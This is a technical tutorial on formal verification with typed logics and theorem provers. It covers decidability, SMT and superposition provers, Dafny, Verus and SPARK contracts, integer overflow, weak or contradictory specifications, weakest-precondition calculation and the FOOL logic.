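# Formal verification of software and AI systems with typed logics and automated theorem provers

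## Typed formulas, validity and the three kinds of prover

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program does what its designers require. An engineer writes the requirement as a formula, translates the program into formulas, and runs a theorem prover. The prover is software that either searches for a proof that the requirement follows from the program's formulas or checks a proof that somebody has supplied. Engineers have used the method mainly where faults are dangerous or expensive, as in train control, aircraft software and operating systems. Researchers now also apply it to neural networks and to code written by AI systems. The formulas are typed, which means that each expression stands for a definite kind of value, most often a Boolean (true or false) or an integer.

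A simple example is a speed limiter, a program that receives two integers, a requested speed r and a maximum m. It returns r if r ≤ m and m otherwise. Its designers want the result never to exceed m.

### Testing and proof

A tester runs the limiter on chosen pairs, such as r = 80 and then r = 120 with m = 100, and checks that each result is at most m. Each passing test is evidence about only one pair. If r and m are 32-bit numbers, there are 2⁶⁴ pairs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 580 years. A proof covers every pair with two cases. If r ≤ m, the result is r, which is at most m. If r > m, the result is m, which is also at most m. The proof assumes that r and m are integers, that the machine compares them correctly, and that the program in the vehicle is the one in the proof. If a sensor delivers miles per hour and m is in kilometres per hour, the proof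 is still valid, but the vehicle can exceed the speed limit.

Sampling can mislead badly, as an example from number theory shows. Suppose somebody conjectures that x³ + y³ + z³ never equals 33 when x, y and z are integers. Nobody found a counterexample for 64 years, until the mathematician Andrew Booker did, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sum-of-Three-Cubes Problem Solved for ‘Stubborn’ Number 33* (2019). The three numbers have sixteen digits each, and the smallest in absolute value is −2,736,111,468,807,040 (Nautilus, *How Search Algorithms Are Changing the Course of Mathematics*). No plausible set of tests would have included this counterexample. The search for a solution for 42 took the combined power of half a million home computers, according to MIT News' *After cracking the “sum of cubes” puzzle for 42*.

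For 32, on the other hand, a two-line proof shows that no three integer cubes add up to it, without checking any of the infinitely many triples. Every integer cube is 0, 1 or −1 plus a multiple of 9, a fact that Epoch AI's *Finding three integer cubes that sum to 114* (2026) uses to rule out a family of targets. Three cubes therefore can't add up to 4 or 5 plus a multiple of 9, and 32 is 27 + 5.

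### Types, terms and interpretations

Most automatic verification tools share a language called many-sorted first-order logic, where "sort" means type. *Formal Foundations*, part of the documentation of the widely used prover cvc5, defines this language starting from a signature, which lists the type names and the function symbols, with the types of each symbol's inputs and output. Variables and constants are terms, and so is a function symbol applied to terms of the right types. A formula is a term whose type is Boolean, so r + 1 is a term and r ≤ m is both a term and a formula. Two quantifiers make larger formulas out of smaller ones. The formula ∀x:Int. φ means that φ holds for every integer x, and ∃x:Int. φ means that φ holds for at least one.

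Type checking happens before any proving starts. *Ints* (Tinelli, 2010) defines the integer vocabulary for SMT-LIB, the common input language of one large family of provers. In it, + takes two integers and gives an integer, while ≤ takes two integers and gives a Boolean. If p is a Boolean, the type checker rejects p + 1 because + needs an integer in place of p. Neither p + 1 nor any formula built on it has a truth value, which is why *The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026) requires scripts to contain only well-typed terms.

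An interpretation gives symbols their meaning by assigning a non-empty set of values to each type, a value to each variable, and to each function symbol a function that returns a value for every input. We can then evaluate a formula from its innermost parts outwards. For example, the formula r ≤ m is false when r = 120 and m = 100.

Whether a formula is true can also depend on the types of its variables. "Some x satisfies 2x = 1" is true if x ranges over the real numbers, because x can be ½, but false if x ranges over the integers, because 2x is then always even. *Reals_Ints* (Tinelli, 2010) therefore declares Int and Real as separate types. An engineer who models a whole-number counter as a real may get a solution from the prover that the program could never produce.

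The definitions so far allow an interpretation in which + means subtraction. A theory is a class of permitted interpretations, so it can exclude this one. In the theory of integers, + means addition and Int means the set of all integers, which has no largest member. Symbols that the theory doesn't constrain can mean anything of the right type. Functions must return a value for every input, so 7 div 0 has a value, but Tinelli's definition of div constrains the result only for non-zero divisors. The formula 7 div 0 = 5 is therefore true under some permitted interpretations and false under others.

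### Validity, satisfiability and proof by refutation

A formula is valid in a theory if it is true under every interpretation that the theory permits, and satisfiable if it is true under at least one. Over the integers, x + 1 > x is valid, x > 5 is satisfiable but not valid, and x < x is not satisfiable. Barrett and colleagues note that a formula is valid exactly when its negation is not satisfiable.

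Automatic provers make constant use of this. Write s for the limiter's result. The program then amounts to the formula

(r ≤ m ∧ s = r) ∨ (r > m ∧ s = m),

where ∧ is "and" and ∨ is "or", and the goal is that this formula implies s ≤ m for all integers r, m and s. The prover assumes the opposite, namely that the program formula is true and yet s > m. In the left-hand case s = r and s > m give r > m, against r ≤ m. In the right-hand case s = m and s > m give m > m. Both cases collapse, the negated goal is unsatisfiable, and the goal is valid.

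Suppose the programmer had typed the comparison the wrong way round, so that the limiter returns r when r > m and m otherwise. The same search then finds r = 120, m = 100 and s = 120. These values are a counterexample, and the programmer can run the limiter on them to see it fail. Refutation is appealing largely because one search can end in either a contradiction, which is a proof, or concrete values that expose a bug, though it may also end in neither.

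### What a machine can decide

A class of formulas is decidable if some algorithm always stops and correctly determines whether any given formula in the class is valid. Formulas with only Boolean variables are decidable, since n variables have 2ⁿ combinations of values and a machine can in principle try them all. With 300 variables, there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe, so practical provers need methods that avoid trying every combination.

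There are infinitely many integers, so trying every value is no longer an option. But Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that the integers with addition and order, now called Presburger arithmetic, are decidable. *An efficient quantifier elimination procedure for Presburger arithmetic* (2024) explains that his method replaces each quantified formula with an equivalent one without the quantifier. For example, "some integer x lies strictly between a and b" becomes a + 1 < b. "Some x satisfies y = x + x" becomes "y is even", so the method also needs divisibility tests. Once every quantifier is gone, only comparisons between particular numbers remain. In the worst case, any procedure of this kind needs triply exponential time. The 2024 paper's procedure removes a block of ∃ quantifiers in singly exponential time, and a search for a counterexample is such a block.

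The linear fragment allows multiplication by a constant, since 3x is short for x + x + x. It covers much of what programs do with counters, indices and limits. To verify programs that make random choices, *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* (Basgöze, Batz and colleagues, 2026) draws a diagram of possible cases and uses a prover to remove the impossible ones. For example, the conditions a < 1, b < 1 and a + 1 ≤ b cannot all hold for natural numbers, though they can for integers (a = −1, b = 0). In one example, this pruning reduced a diagram from 1,923,612 nodes to 1,723.

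No prover can decide every formula that multiplies one integer variable by another, and this is a problem when verifying programs that do so. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method to determine whether any given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has an integer solution, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no such algorithm exists. The claim that an equation has no integer solution can be written as a typed formula, such as ∀x, y, z:Int. P(x, y, z) ≠ 0 for a polynomial P in three variables. A prover that decided all formulas with integer multiplication would therefore be the method Hilbert wanted.

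It is easy to decide whether a polynomial equation with one unknown has an integer solution, because the coefficients limit the size of any solution and a machine can try every integer within that limit. Equations of degree two are decidable with any number of unknowns, according to *Diophantine Equations over Z* (2025). Sun (2026), in *On Hilbert's tenth problem over the integers with few unknowns*, shows that no algorithm works for nine unknowns with no limit on the degree, improving on an earlier figure of eleven. The general question is open for two to eight unknowns. Presburger arithmetic avoids the problem by allowing addition but not multiplication of variables. However, Bacik, Nieuwveld and colleagues (2026), in *On Variable-Bounded Non-Linear Expansions of Presburger Arithmetic*, point out that adding a test for perfect squares to full Presburger arithmetic makes it undecidable,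 because multiplication can be defined using squares. The theory of the real numbers, by contrast, is decidable even with both addition and multiplication.

### Soundness, completeness and the proofs that never come

A prover is sound if every formula it proves is valid. It is complete if it can prove every valid formula, given enough time and memory. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a prover that proves nothing is sound and one that accepts every formula is complete. Even a sound and complete prover may run forever on a formula that is not valid.

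No prover for integer arithmetic with multiplication can be both sound and complete, so a sound one must miss some valid formulas. If a prover were both, we could decide whether any equation has an integer solution by running the prover on the claim that it has none while searching through all combinations of integers. If a solution exists, the search eventually finds it. Otherwise, the prover eventually proves that there is none. This procedure would always stop with the right answer, but Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can do this for every equation.

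The argument also shows that the gap lies in confirming true properties. If a property of this kind is false, a long enough search will in principle find a counterexample, but if it is true, the search may never end. A user whose prover has run for an hour without a result therefore cannot tell whether the property is true or false.

Undecidability is a property of whole classes of formulas and does not make any particular formula hopeless, but even very short formulas can be hard to settle. For *On the shortest open cubic equations* (2026), a computer generated every cubic equation of a certain short length and discarded those with a known solution or an elementary obstruction, which left six. The paper uses a method from number theory called cubic reciprocity to prove that one of them, 2 + 4x³ + 3xy² + z³ = 0, has no integer solution, and leaves the other five open. According to Epoch AI,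 nobody knew as of July 2026 whether three integer cubes can add up to 114. Program properties are seldom this hard. Still, an engineer whose proof stalls on a product of two variables should expect to do some of the work by fixing one factor to a constant, supplying an intermediate fact, or moving to a tool in which people write the proof themselves.

### Three kinds of prover

**SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers** decide whether a typed formula is satisfiable, using a specialised procedure for each theory, such as integers, reals, arrays, strings or fixed-width machine words. Z3 and cvc5 are well-known examples. Barrett and colleagues attribute the solvers' speed to this specialisation and to restricting the input, typically to formulas without quantifiers. An SMT solver can check the limiter easily, and when a property fails, it can usually return values that violate it. SMT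 solvers are less dependable outside the decidable fragments. On formulas with many quantifiers or with products of integer variables, they may run out of time or return "unknown".

**Superposition provers**, such as Vampire and E, accept formulas in first-order logic with equality, including all its quantifiers. They derive consequences from the axioms and the negated goal until they reach a contradiction. The underlying method is complete, meaning that if the goal follows from the axioms, a fair search eventually finds a proof. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm decides validity in first-order logic, so such a prover may run forever on a goal that does not follow. These provers suit requirements about every user, every file or every message in a system. They are weaker at arithmetic because they work best from a list of axioms, and no list that a machine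 could generate captures all the truths of integer addition and multiplication. Some of them, including Vampire, have added arithmetic reasoning.

**Proof assistants** such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle leave most of the search to whoever writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. Their logic is much richer than that of the automatic tools, with induction and quantifiers over functions and sets, so a proof can cover programs and mathematics well beyond those tools' reach. *A Formal Proof of Complexity Bounds on Diophantine Equations* (2025) reports an Isabelle proof of the eleven-unknowns theorem, and a library for Rocq contains a full proof of the negative answer to Hilbert's question. Writing such proofs is laborious, since a step that a mathematician would call obvious may take many lines. Isabelle's Sledgehammer command saves some of this work by sending a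 pending step to SMT solvers and superposition provers, then using what they find to build a proof that the kernel can check.

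## Writing the property down and choosing the integer type

Before running any of these provers, an engineer has to write down what the program must do. A limiter that only picks the smaller of two numbers leaves little to specify, so the example from here on is slightly more complex. This limiter takes the current speed v and a requested increase d, both non-negative integers, and a Boolean armed, which is true when the limit is in force. The variable r now stands for the result, which is 100 if armed is true and v + d is above 100, and v + d otherwise.

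Dafny is a programming language with specifications built in. In its notation, the limiter and a first attempt at a specification look like this:

```
method Limit(v: int, d: int, armed: bool) returns (r: int)
  requires v >= 0 && d >= 0
  ensures armed ==> r <= 100
  ensures r >= 0
{
  if armed && v + d > 100 { r := 100; } else { r := v + d; }
}
```

### What the contract commits each side to

The "requires" line is the precondition, which the caller must establish, and the "ensures" lines are postconditions, which hold when the procedure returns. Programmers call the two together a contract. The arrow ==> means "implies", so the first postcondition constrains r only when the limiter is armed.

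A contract lets the verifier check a procedure separately from its callers. When the verifier checks the body of Limit, it assumes the precondition and must prove the postconditions. When it checks a procedure that calls Limit, it must prove the precondition and may then assume the postconditions, without analyzing the body. If an engineer later rewrites the body, every caller's proof therefore remains valid as long as the new body meets the contract.

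The drawback is that callers can rely only on what the contract states. The guide to Verus, a verifier for Rust, illustrates this with a function that multiplies an 8-bit number by 8. The function returns 80 when given 10, but Verus cannot prove this in the calling code unless the contract includes the postcondition that the result is 8 times the input. Similarly, a caller of Limit(60, 30, true) can prove that r lies between 0 and 100, but not that it is 90.

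### Loops, invariants and termination

Suppose a controller starts at speed 0 and applies the armed limiter to a list of increases, one after another:

```
method Run(ds: seq<int>) returns (v: int)
  requires forall i :: 0 <= i < |ds| ==> ds[i] >= 0
  ensures 0 <= v <= 100
{
  v := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < |ds|
    invariant 0 <= i <= |ds|
    invariant 0 <= v <= 100
    decreases |ds| - i
  {
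    v := Limit(v, ds[i], true);
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

Here |ds| is the length of the list. Because the list can have any length, the verifier can't check each pass of the loop separately, so it uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. The invariant that matters here is 0 ≤ v ≤ 100. It holds at the start, when v = 0. If it holds before a pass, then v ≥ 0 and ds[i] ≥ 0, so the call meets Limit's precondition, and Limit's postconditions guarantee that the new v is between 0 and 100. The invariant is therefore still true after the last pass, and it is the postcondition of Run.

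The invariant 0 ≤ v ≤ 100 needs both bounds. The verifier uses v ≥ 0 to show that the next call satisfies its precondition, and v ≤ 100 to bound the final speed. The upper bound can't be v < 100, because one pass may return exactly 100. The other invariant, 0 ≤ i ≤ |ds|, keeps the index in range. It has to allow i = |ds| because i has that value when the loop ends.

None of this proves that the loop ends. If the programmer forgot the line i := i + 1, both invariants would still hold after every pass, and the program would apply the first increase forever. The "decreases" line gives a termination measure, here the number of increases left. The verifier checks that this number falls on every pass and never drops below 0, so the loop must end.

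Termination matters even for definitions that never run. Verus rejects a function defined by bogus(i) = bogus(i) + 1, because the recursion never ends. If it accepted the definition, bogus(3) would equal bogus(3) + 1, so 0 would equal 1, and a user could prove anything.

### Mathematical integers and machine integers

Dafny's int type represents the mathematical integers, and Limit meets its contract for every input of that type. A small controller might instead store speeds as signed 8-bit integers, which run from −128 to 127. On most processors a sum that is too large wraps around, so 100 + 100 gives 200 − 256 = −56. With v = d = 100 and armed true, the limiter compares −56 with 100, does not intervene, and returns r = −56. This result satisfies the first postcondition, since −56 ≤ 100, but violates the second.

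An engineer who wrote only "if armed then r ≤ 100", which looks like the safety property, could prove it even for the wrapping 8-bit program. The routine-looking second line exposes the fault. The inputs that cause it are plausible, because a speed of 100 satisfies the loop invariant and Run's precondition allows an increase of 100.

The first step in the repair is to test d > 100 − v instead of v + d > 100, where the addition can overflow. The subtraction cannot, because for v between 0 and 127 its result lies between −27 and 100. An armed limiter then adds only when the sum is at most 100. An unarmed limiter can still overflow, so the contract also needs the precondition armed || v + d <= 127, where || means "or".

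That precondition contains the same sum. If the sum wrapped there too, −56 <= 127 would be true, and the precondition would admit the case it is meant to exclude. Verus avoids this by treating the sum of two machine integers in a specification as a mathematical integer, as its *Arithmetic in spec code* explains. In code that will run, Verus keeps the machine type and requires a proof that no operation overflows.

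One way to supply that proof is to put bounds in the precondition. Verus's *Proving Absence of Overflow* also describes an addition that checks for overflow at run time and returns "none" instead of a wrong sum. For long chains of additions, programmers can use checked integer types that track the true value for the proof only. These types make the program slightly slower and use slightly more memory, but the programmer doesn't have to prove how large each intermediate result can get.

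### The bug in binary search

Binary search finds a value in a sorted array by looking at the middle element and discarding the half that cannot contain the value, again and again. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that the version he had written for Java's standard library was wrong, and so was the version that Jon Bentley had proved correct and tested in his book *Programming Pearls*. The fault was in the line that finds the middle:

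```
int mid = (low + high) / 2;
```

Java's int has 32 bits, and its largest value is 2,147,483,647. If low is 1,500,000,000 and high is 1,600,000,000, the sum wraps to −1,194,967,296 and mid becomes −597,483,648. Java then stops with an error because an array index can't be negative, while in C the consequences are unpredictable. The fault can appear only in arrays of about a billion elements or more, which were inconceivable when Bentley wrote the book. The Java version had been in use for about nine years when the fault broke somebody's program.

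Bentley's text describes the corresponding line as setting m to the average of the two bounds, rounded down. This is true over the mathematical integers. Dafny (2023) verifies an example binary search that uses the same expression, which is correct there because Dafny's int does not overflow. One of Bloch's fixes is low + (high − low) / 2, which, like the repaired limiter, subtracts before it adds. His first fix for C had to be corrected in 2008 because it relied on a signed addition, whose result the C standard leaves undefined on overflow.

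Bloch concluded that proving a program correct is not enough and that one must also test it, but the case only partly supports this. Ordinary tests would also have missed the bug, because they would not have included an array of a billion elements. The proof was about a different integer type from the one in the program, and a verifier working with 32-bit integers would have rejected the line.

### Division by zero and other partial operations

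Some operations have no sensible result for some inputs. If the controller also reports the average increase, it divides a total by |ds|, which is 0 for an empty list. A verifier treats this division as a hidden assertion that the divisor is not 0, and the programmer must prove it, typically with the precondition |ds| > 0. Similarly, reading ds[i] requires a proof that i is a valid position in the list. Division can also overflow, because −128 / −1 is 128, which does not fit into a signed 8-bit integer.

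The tools treat division by zero differently in specifications. Dafny requires a non-zero divisor there too. Verus treats x / 0 as an unspecified integer, like 7 div 0 in the theory of integers, so it accepts the statement x / 0 == x / 0. In Verus, a postcondition that defines the average as total / |ds| therefore doesn't determine the result for the empty list, and Verus reports no error.

Even when an expression has a value in both the program and the specification, the two values may differ. Rust rounds integer quotients towards zero, so −7 / 2 is −3 in the program. Verus specifications use Euclidean division, in which the remainder is never negative, so −7 / 2 is −4 in the specification.

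### Specifications that ask for too little

A limiter with the one-line body r := 0 passes both of the original postconditions, and the vehicle never moves. The contract says how fast the vehicle may go but not that it should go at all. Two further postconditions close the gap:

```
  ensures !armed || v + d <= 100 ==> r == v + d
  ensures armed && v + d > 100 ==> r == 100
```

Here ! means "not". The two lines determine r for every permitted input, and they imply the original two. They also nearly repeat the program, so a misunderstanding is likely to appear in both. The line "if armed then r ≤ 100" is still worth keeping in the contract, because an engineer can quickly compare it with the written safety requirement.

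The overlap shrinks when the specification is simpler than the code. A binary search should return a position where the value occurs, or −1 if it is not in the array, and a specification can state this without mentioning midpoints or halves. Dafny's example omits this requirement, so the tool proves only that every array access is in range, and the program could return any number and still pass verification. The omission may be deliberate, since many projects only want to rule out crashes, but "verified" then doesn't mean that the search returns the right answer.

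In the same example, a clue to the omission is that the proof never uses the precondition that the array is sorted. Indices stay in range whether or not it is. When an assumption looks essential but turns out to be redundant, a postcondition is often missing.

Most contracts also leave out running time. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) had language models write verified Dafny solutions to competition problems, then translated the solutions into Python and ran them against the original tests. Of 75 verified solutions to easy problems, 32 passed, 39 ran out of time, 4 ran out of memory, and none gave a wrong answer. Part of the slowness came from the translation, but the contracts also set no limit on running time, so the models could write programs that were easy to prove but slow to run.

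### Assumptions that contradict each other

A contract can also fail in the opposite direction, by assuming too much. A procedure with the preconditions x > 10 and x < 5 and the postcondition x == 42 verifies, because the prover finds a contradiction in the assumptions alone, without using the negated goal.

How much harm a contradiction does depends on where it is. In a precondition it is fairly easy to notice, because no caller can satisfy it and the first attempt to call the procedure fails. In the postcondition of an unverified procedure, such as one written in another language or not written yet, it affects every caller. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) gives the example of a search function without a body, whose reasonable-looking postcondition promises a position strictly between the indices "beg" and "end". No integer lies strictly between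 0 and 1, so after a call with those values Dafny proves whatever the caller asserts, including that an element of the list [42, 43] equals 45.

A contract on machine integers can imply such a contradiction without stating it. In AdaCore's manual for SPARK, a verifiable subset of Ada, *How to Write Subprogram Contracts* describes a function that is supposed to return X + Y as a machine integer for all machine integers X and Y. For large inputs the sum does not fit in a machine integer, so the contract is infeasible, and assuming it could invalidate the proof of every procedure that calls the function, directly or indirectly. SPARK checks functions written entirely in the subset, so the risk comes from code outside it. By default, the tool assumes a suspect postcondition only for inputs on which the program actually calls the function, which reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

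Most verifiers also have an "assume" statement, which adds a fact without proof. In Verus, assume(false) lets you prove that 2 + 2 = 5. An assumption that is consistent but untrue is harder to catch. In AdaCore's *How to Use GNATprove in a Team*, a programmer justifies adding 1 to a clock counter by assuming that the device never stays on long enough for the counter to overflow. The assumption contradicts nothing in the program, so only someone who knows how people use the device can judge it.

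### Checking the specification

The simplest test for contradictory assumptions is to try to prove "false". The engineer writes `assert false` at the start of a procedure, after a call or inside a loop, and runs the verifier. If the assertion passes, either the assumptions at that point contradict each other or the program can never reach that point. If it fails, that suggests the assumptions are consistent but doesn't guarantee it, because the solver may have missed a contradiction.

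Several tools automate this under the name of smoke testing. Tomb and Joshi describe a method that takes less computation, which Dafny now offers. When an SMT solver refutes the negated goal, it can also list the statements it used. If the negated goal is not on the list, the assumptions alone were contradictory. The list may contain more than the solver needed, so this check can also miss a contradiction. On one industrial project, the method gave 78 warnings, while smoke testing gave 2,897, too many to sort through. Across four projects, Tomb and Joshi's method gave 707 warnings, of which 537 concerned assumptions or assertions that were merely redundant. The most serious finding was a contradiction among the background axioms that Dafny adds to every program. Dafny's developers have since removed the contradiction.

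Weak specifications need a different test, in which the engineer breaks the code on purpose. If the verifier still accepts the limiter after the engineer replaces its body with r := 0, the contract is too weak. But an accepted change doesn't always mean the contract is weak. Replacing > 100 with >= 100 in the original limiter makes no difference, since the result is 100 either way when v + d = 100.

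Tomb and Joshi's method can also flag lines that the proof doesn't use, but it would not find the weakness in the limiter's first contract, which is that r := 0 would satisfy it as well as r := v + d does. The method would not flag r := v + d, because the proof uses that line to show that r stays within its bounds.

Running the specification on known inputs does find it. An engineer who knows that an armed limiter should turn 60 and 30 into 90 can write:

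```
var r := Limit(60, 30, true);
assert r == 90;
```

The assertion fails under the first contract, because the caller may assume only that r lies between 0 and 100, but it passes under the stronger one. Testing a handful of such cases, including some at the boundaries, takes a few minutes. Recursive specifications may need extra help. For example, Verus at first fails to prove that the numbers from 0 to 10 add up to 55 because it expands a recursive definition only once by default, so the user has to raise the limit.

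### Five ways to write the same contract

Dafny, Verus, SPARK, Why3 and Liquid Haskell can all express the limiter's contract. Why3 is a verification platform with its own language, WhyML. Liquid Haskell extends Haskell with refinement types, which are ordinary types with a condition attached. The tools differ mainly in where the contract goes and which integers they assume.

| Tool | Where the contract goes | Integers | Overflow |
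|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | requires and ensures, in Dafny's own language | mathematical by default, bounded types on request | checked for bounded types |
| Verus | requires and ensures, in Rust code | Rust's machine types in code, mathematical in specifications | checked |
| SPARK | Pre and Post, in Ada code | machine types and ranges chosen by the programmer | checked |
| Why3 | requires and ensures, in WhyML | mathematical by default, machine types from a library | checked through the library's preconditions |
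| Liquid Haskell | conditions inside Haskell types | Haskell's machine Int, treated as mathematical | not checked by default |

Liquid Haskell is the most likely to repeat Bentley's mistake, because it reasons about mathematical integers while the compiled program uses 64-bit ones. To catch overflow, the user has to give the arithmetic operators stricter types. Dafny avoids the mismatch by compiling int to integers of unlimited size, which are slower. In Verus and SPARK, the programmer has to consider overflow from the first addition. AdaCore gives the example of a procedure that adds two 32-bit integers. SPARK reports a possible overflow, gives values that cause it, and suggests mentioning both variables in a precondition.

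In Liquid Haskell the limiter's result has the type {r:Int | 0 <= r && (armed => r <= 100)}. The loop becomes a recursive function, and the invariant becomes the type of the speed that the function passes to itself, {v:Int | 0 <= v && v <= 100}, which the tool can often infer. Similarly, a programmer using SPARK or Dafny can declare a speed type that runs from 0 to 100 instead of repeating the bounds. A type suits a condition on one value that always holds, but a postcondition is usually easier to read for a relation between several values, such as r == v + d.

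As AdaCore's *Proof of Program Integrity* explains, Ada contracts were designed mainly for run-time checking, so a team can also compile a SPARK contract into its tests and see whether it accepts results known to be correct.

The tools also differ in how much they help users detect contradictions. Dafny has the warnings described above, and Why3 has smoke testing. SPARK can warn about preconditions and postconditions that are always false, but these warnings are off by default because each check takes an extra prover call of about a second. A contributor's proposal to add a check like Dafny's to Verus was still awaiting acceptance in May 2026. Meanwhile, Verus users can write assert(false) by hand.

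## Turning a program into a formula

A verifier combines the code with its contract to produce a verification condition, a formula whose validity implies that the code meets the contract. Most verifiers work backwards from the postcondition, using a method Edsger Dijkstra set out in the 1970s. For a statement S and a formula Q, the weakest precondition wp(S, Q) is the least demanding condition that, if it holds before S runs, guarantees Q afterwards. For example, if S is r := v + d and Q is r ≤ 100, the weakest precondition is v + d ≤ 100.

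### Working backwards from the postcondition

Each kind of statement has its own rule. In the table, ⇒ means "implies" and ¬ means "not".

| Statement | Weakest precondition for Q |
|---|---|
| x := e | Q with e in place of x |
| S; T | wp(S, wp(T, Q)) |
| if b { S } else { T } | (b ⇒ wp(S, Q)) ∧ (¬b ⇒ wp(T, Q)) |
| assert P | P ∧ Q |
| assume P | P ⇒ Q |

For the limiter with its first contract, Q is (armed ⇒ r ≤ 100) ∧ r ≥ 0. The verifier starts with the two assignments, combines them with the rule for conditionals, and finally adds the contract's precondition:

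1. For r := 100, the rule gives (armed ⇒ 100 ≤ 100) ∧ 100 ≥ 0.
2. For r := v + d, it gives (armed ⇒ v + d ≤ 100) ∧ v + d ≥ 0.
3. For the whole conditional, it gives (armed ∧ v + d > 100 ⇒ line 1) ∧ (¬(armed ∧ v + d > 100) ⇒ line 2).
4. The verification condition is v ≥ 0 ∧ d ≥ 0 ⇒ line 3.

The formula now contains only the inputs, not the result r. Line 1 is always true. For line 2, suppose the test armed ∧ v + d > 100 fails. If armed is true, then v + d is at most 100, and v + d ≥ 0 follows from the precondition. The condition is therefore valid over the mathematical integers. For the 8-bit program, the verifier has to translate + as addition that wraps around. Line 2 then fails for v = d = 100, because v + d wraps around to −56, which is less than 0.

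### Arrays, calls and loops

Assignments to array elements need more care. Suppose the program runs a[i] := 5 and Q is a[j] = 3. Replacing a[i] by 5 leaves Q unchanged, because a[i] does not occur in it, but Q is false after the assignment if i = j. Verifiers therefore treat the statement as an assignment to the whole array, a := store(a, i, 5). Reading position j of the new array gives 5 if i = j, and otherwise the old a[j].

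For a procedure call, the verifier asserts the precondition, lets the result take any value, and assumes the postcondition.

For a loop with invariant I, test b and body S, the verifier produces

I ∧ ∀x. ((I ∧ b ⇒ wp(S, I)) ∧ (I ∧ ¬b ⇒ Q)),

where x stands for all the variables that S assigns. The quantifier discards everything known about these variables except the invariant. Because the formula depends on the invariant that the engineer chose, it is a sufficient precondition but not always the weakest one.

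The program Run, which applies the armed limiter to a list ds of increases, has the invariant 0 ≤ i ≤ |ds| ∧ 0 ≤ v ≤ 100. Its three conditions are:

- **Entry:** 0 ≤ 0 ≤ |ds| ∧ 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 100.
- **Preservation:** if I holds and i < |ds|, then v ≥ 0 ∧ ds[i] ≥ 0 ∧ ∀r:Int. (0 ≤ r ≤ 100 ⇒ 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ |ds| ∧ 0 ≤ r ≤ 100).
- **Exit:** if I holds and i ≥ |ds|, then 0 ≤ v ≤ 100.

The loop never assigns to ds, so the prover can use Run's precondition that every increase is non-negative to show ds[i] ≥ 0. The verifier adds separate conditions for the array index and for termination.

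An example in *The Vampire and the FOOL* (Kotelnikov, Kovács and colleagues, 2015) shows why all three conditions matter (FOOL is a logic described below). The loop goes through an array with a counter a and copies the positive elements into a second array. As printed, the loop runs while a ≤ k, and the invariant also includes a ≤ k. The exit condition therefore assumes both a ≤ k and a > k, a contradiction that makes it valid whatever the loop is supposed to achieve. The preservation condition reveals the mistake because it fails when the last pass raises a from k to k + 1. At this point the paper assumes the invariant and only outlines how to check preservation. Changing the bound in the invariant to a ≤ k + 1 fixes the mistake.

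### How the formula can grow exponentially

The rule for conditionals copies Q into both branches. Consider a program that lowers a speed for up to three reasons:

```
if wet  { v := v - 10; }
if dark { v := v - 20; }
if busy { v := v - 30; }
```

The precondition and the postcondition are both v ≤ 100. Working backwards, the last conditional gives

(busy ⇒ v − 30 ≤ 100) ∧ (¬busy ⇒ v ≤ 100),

with two copies of the postcondition. The middle conditional copies this whole formula, which makes four, and the first makes eight. The last copy to be read off, where all three tests are true, is v − 10 − 20 − 30 ≤ 100. With 30 conditionals there would be more than a billion copies. Assignments alone can have the same effect, since 30 repetitions of x := x + x turn one x into 2³⁰.

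One remedy is to name the intermediate values. In single-assignment form, each variable receives a value only once, so the speed becomes v₀ at the start and v₁, v₂ and v₃ after the three conditionals. The first conditional becomes

(wet ⇒ v₁ = v₀ − 10) ∧ (¬wet ⇒ v₁ = v₀),

and the other two have the same form. Together with v₀ ≤ 100, these formulas must imply v₃ ≤ 100.

The other remedy is to use a logic that has the program's own constructs:

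```
let v = if wet  then v - 10 else v in
let v = if dark then v - 20 else v in
let v = if busy then v - 30 else v in
v <= 100
```

In each line, the v to the right of the equals sign is the old value. The formula "let x = e in Q" means the same as Q with e in place of x, so "let" expresses the assignment rule but leaves the substitution to the prover, which can perform or avoid it.

| Method | Tests, 3 conditionals | Copies of postcondition | Tests, 30 conditionals | Copies of postcondition |
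|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 14 | 8 | 2,147,483,646 | 1,073,741,824 |
| Named values | 6 | 1 | 60 | 1 |
| let and if-then-else | 3 | 1 | 30 | 1 |

A short formula can still be hard to prove, since the program still has eight possible paths. But with named values, a prover can show that v₁ ≤ v₀, then v₂ ≤ v₁, then v₃ ≤ v₂, without going through all eight.

When a conditional changes several variables, the "let" has to set them all at once. A program that swaps two speeds, lo and hi, if they are in the wrong order should leave lo ≤ hi, and this property becomes:

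```
let (lo, hi) = if lo > hi then (hi, lo) else (lo, hi) in
lo <= hi
```

The size of such a formula is at most proportional to the number of variables times the number of statements.

### FOOL, a logic in which formulas are values

SMT solvers have long accepted "let" and "if-then-else", but most superposition provers had not. Traditional first-order logic also separates formulas, which are true or false, from terms, which stand for values. The limiter's input `armed` doesn't fit this division, because the program both tests it, like a formula, and passes it to a procedure, like a value. *A First Class Boolean Sort in First-Order Theorem Proving and TPTP* (Kotelnikov, Kovács and Voronkov, 2015) introduced FOOL, a first-order logic with a Boolean sort, which removes the division.

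In FOOL a formula is simply a term of type Boolean, and the Boolean type always has exactly two values. Six rules determine the type of every expression:

| Expression | What the rule requires | Type |
|---|---|---|
| x | x is a variable of type σ | σ |
| f(t₁, …, tₙ) | the arguments have the types that f takes, and f returns type σ | σ |
| if φ then s else t | φ is Boolean, and s and t both have type σ | σ |
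| let f(x₁, …, xₙ) = s in t | s is well typed given the types of x₁ to xₙ, and t has type τ given the resulting type of f | τ |
| s = t | s and t have the same type | Boolean |
| ∀x:σ. φ or ∃x:σ. φ | φ is Boolean when x has type σ | Boolean |

Connectives such as ∧ and ¬ are functions from Booleans to Booleans, so the second rule covers them. If "limit" takes two integers and a Boolean and returns an integer, then limit(v, d, v > 50) is a well-typed integer term with a formula as its third argument.

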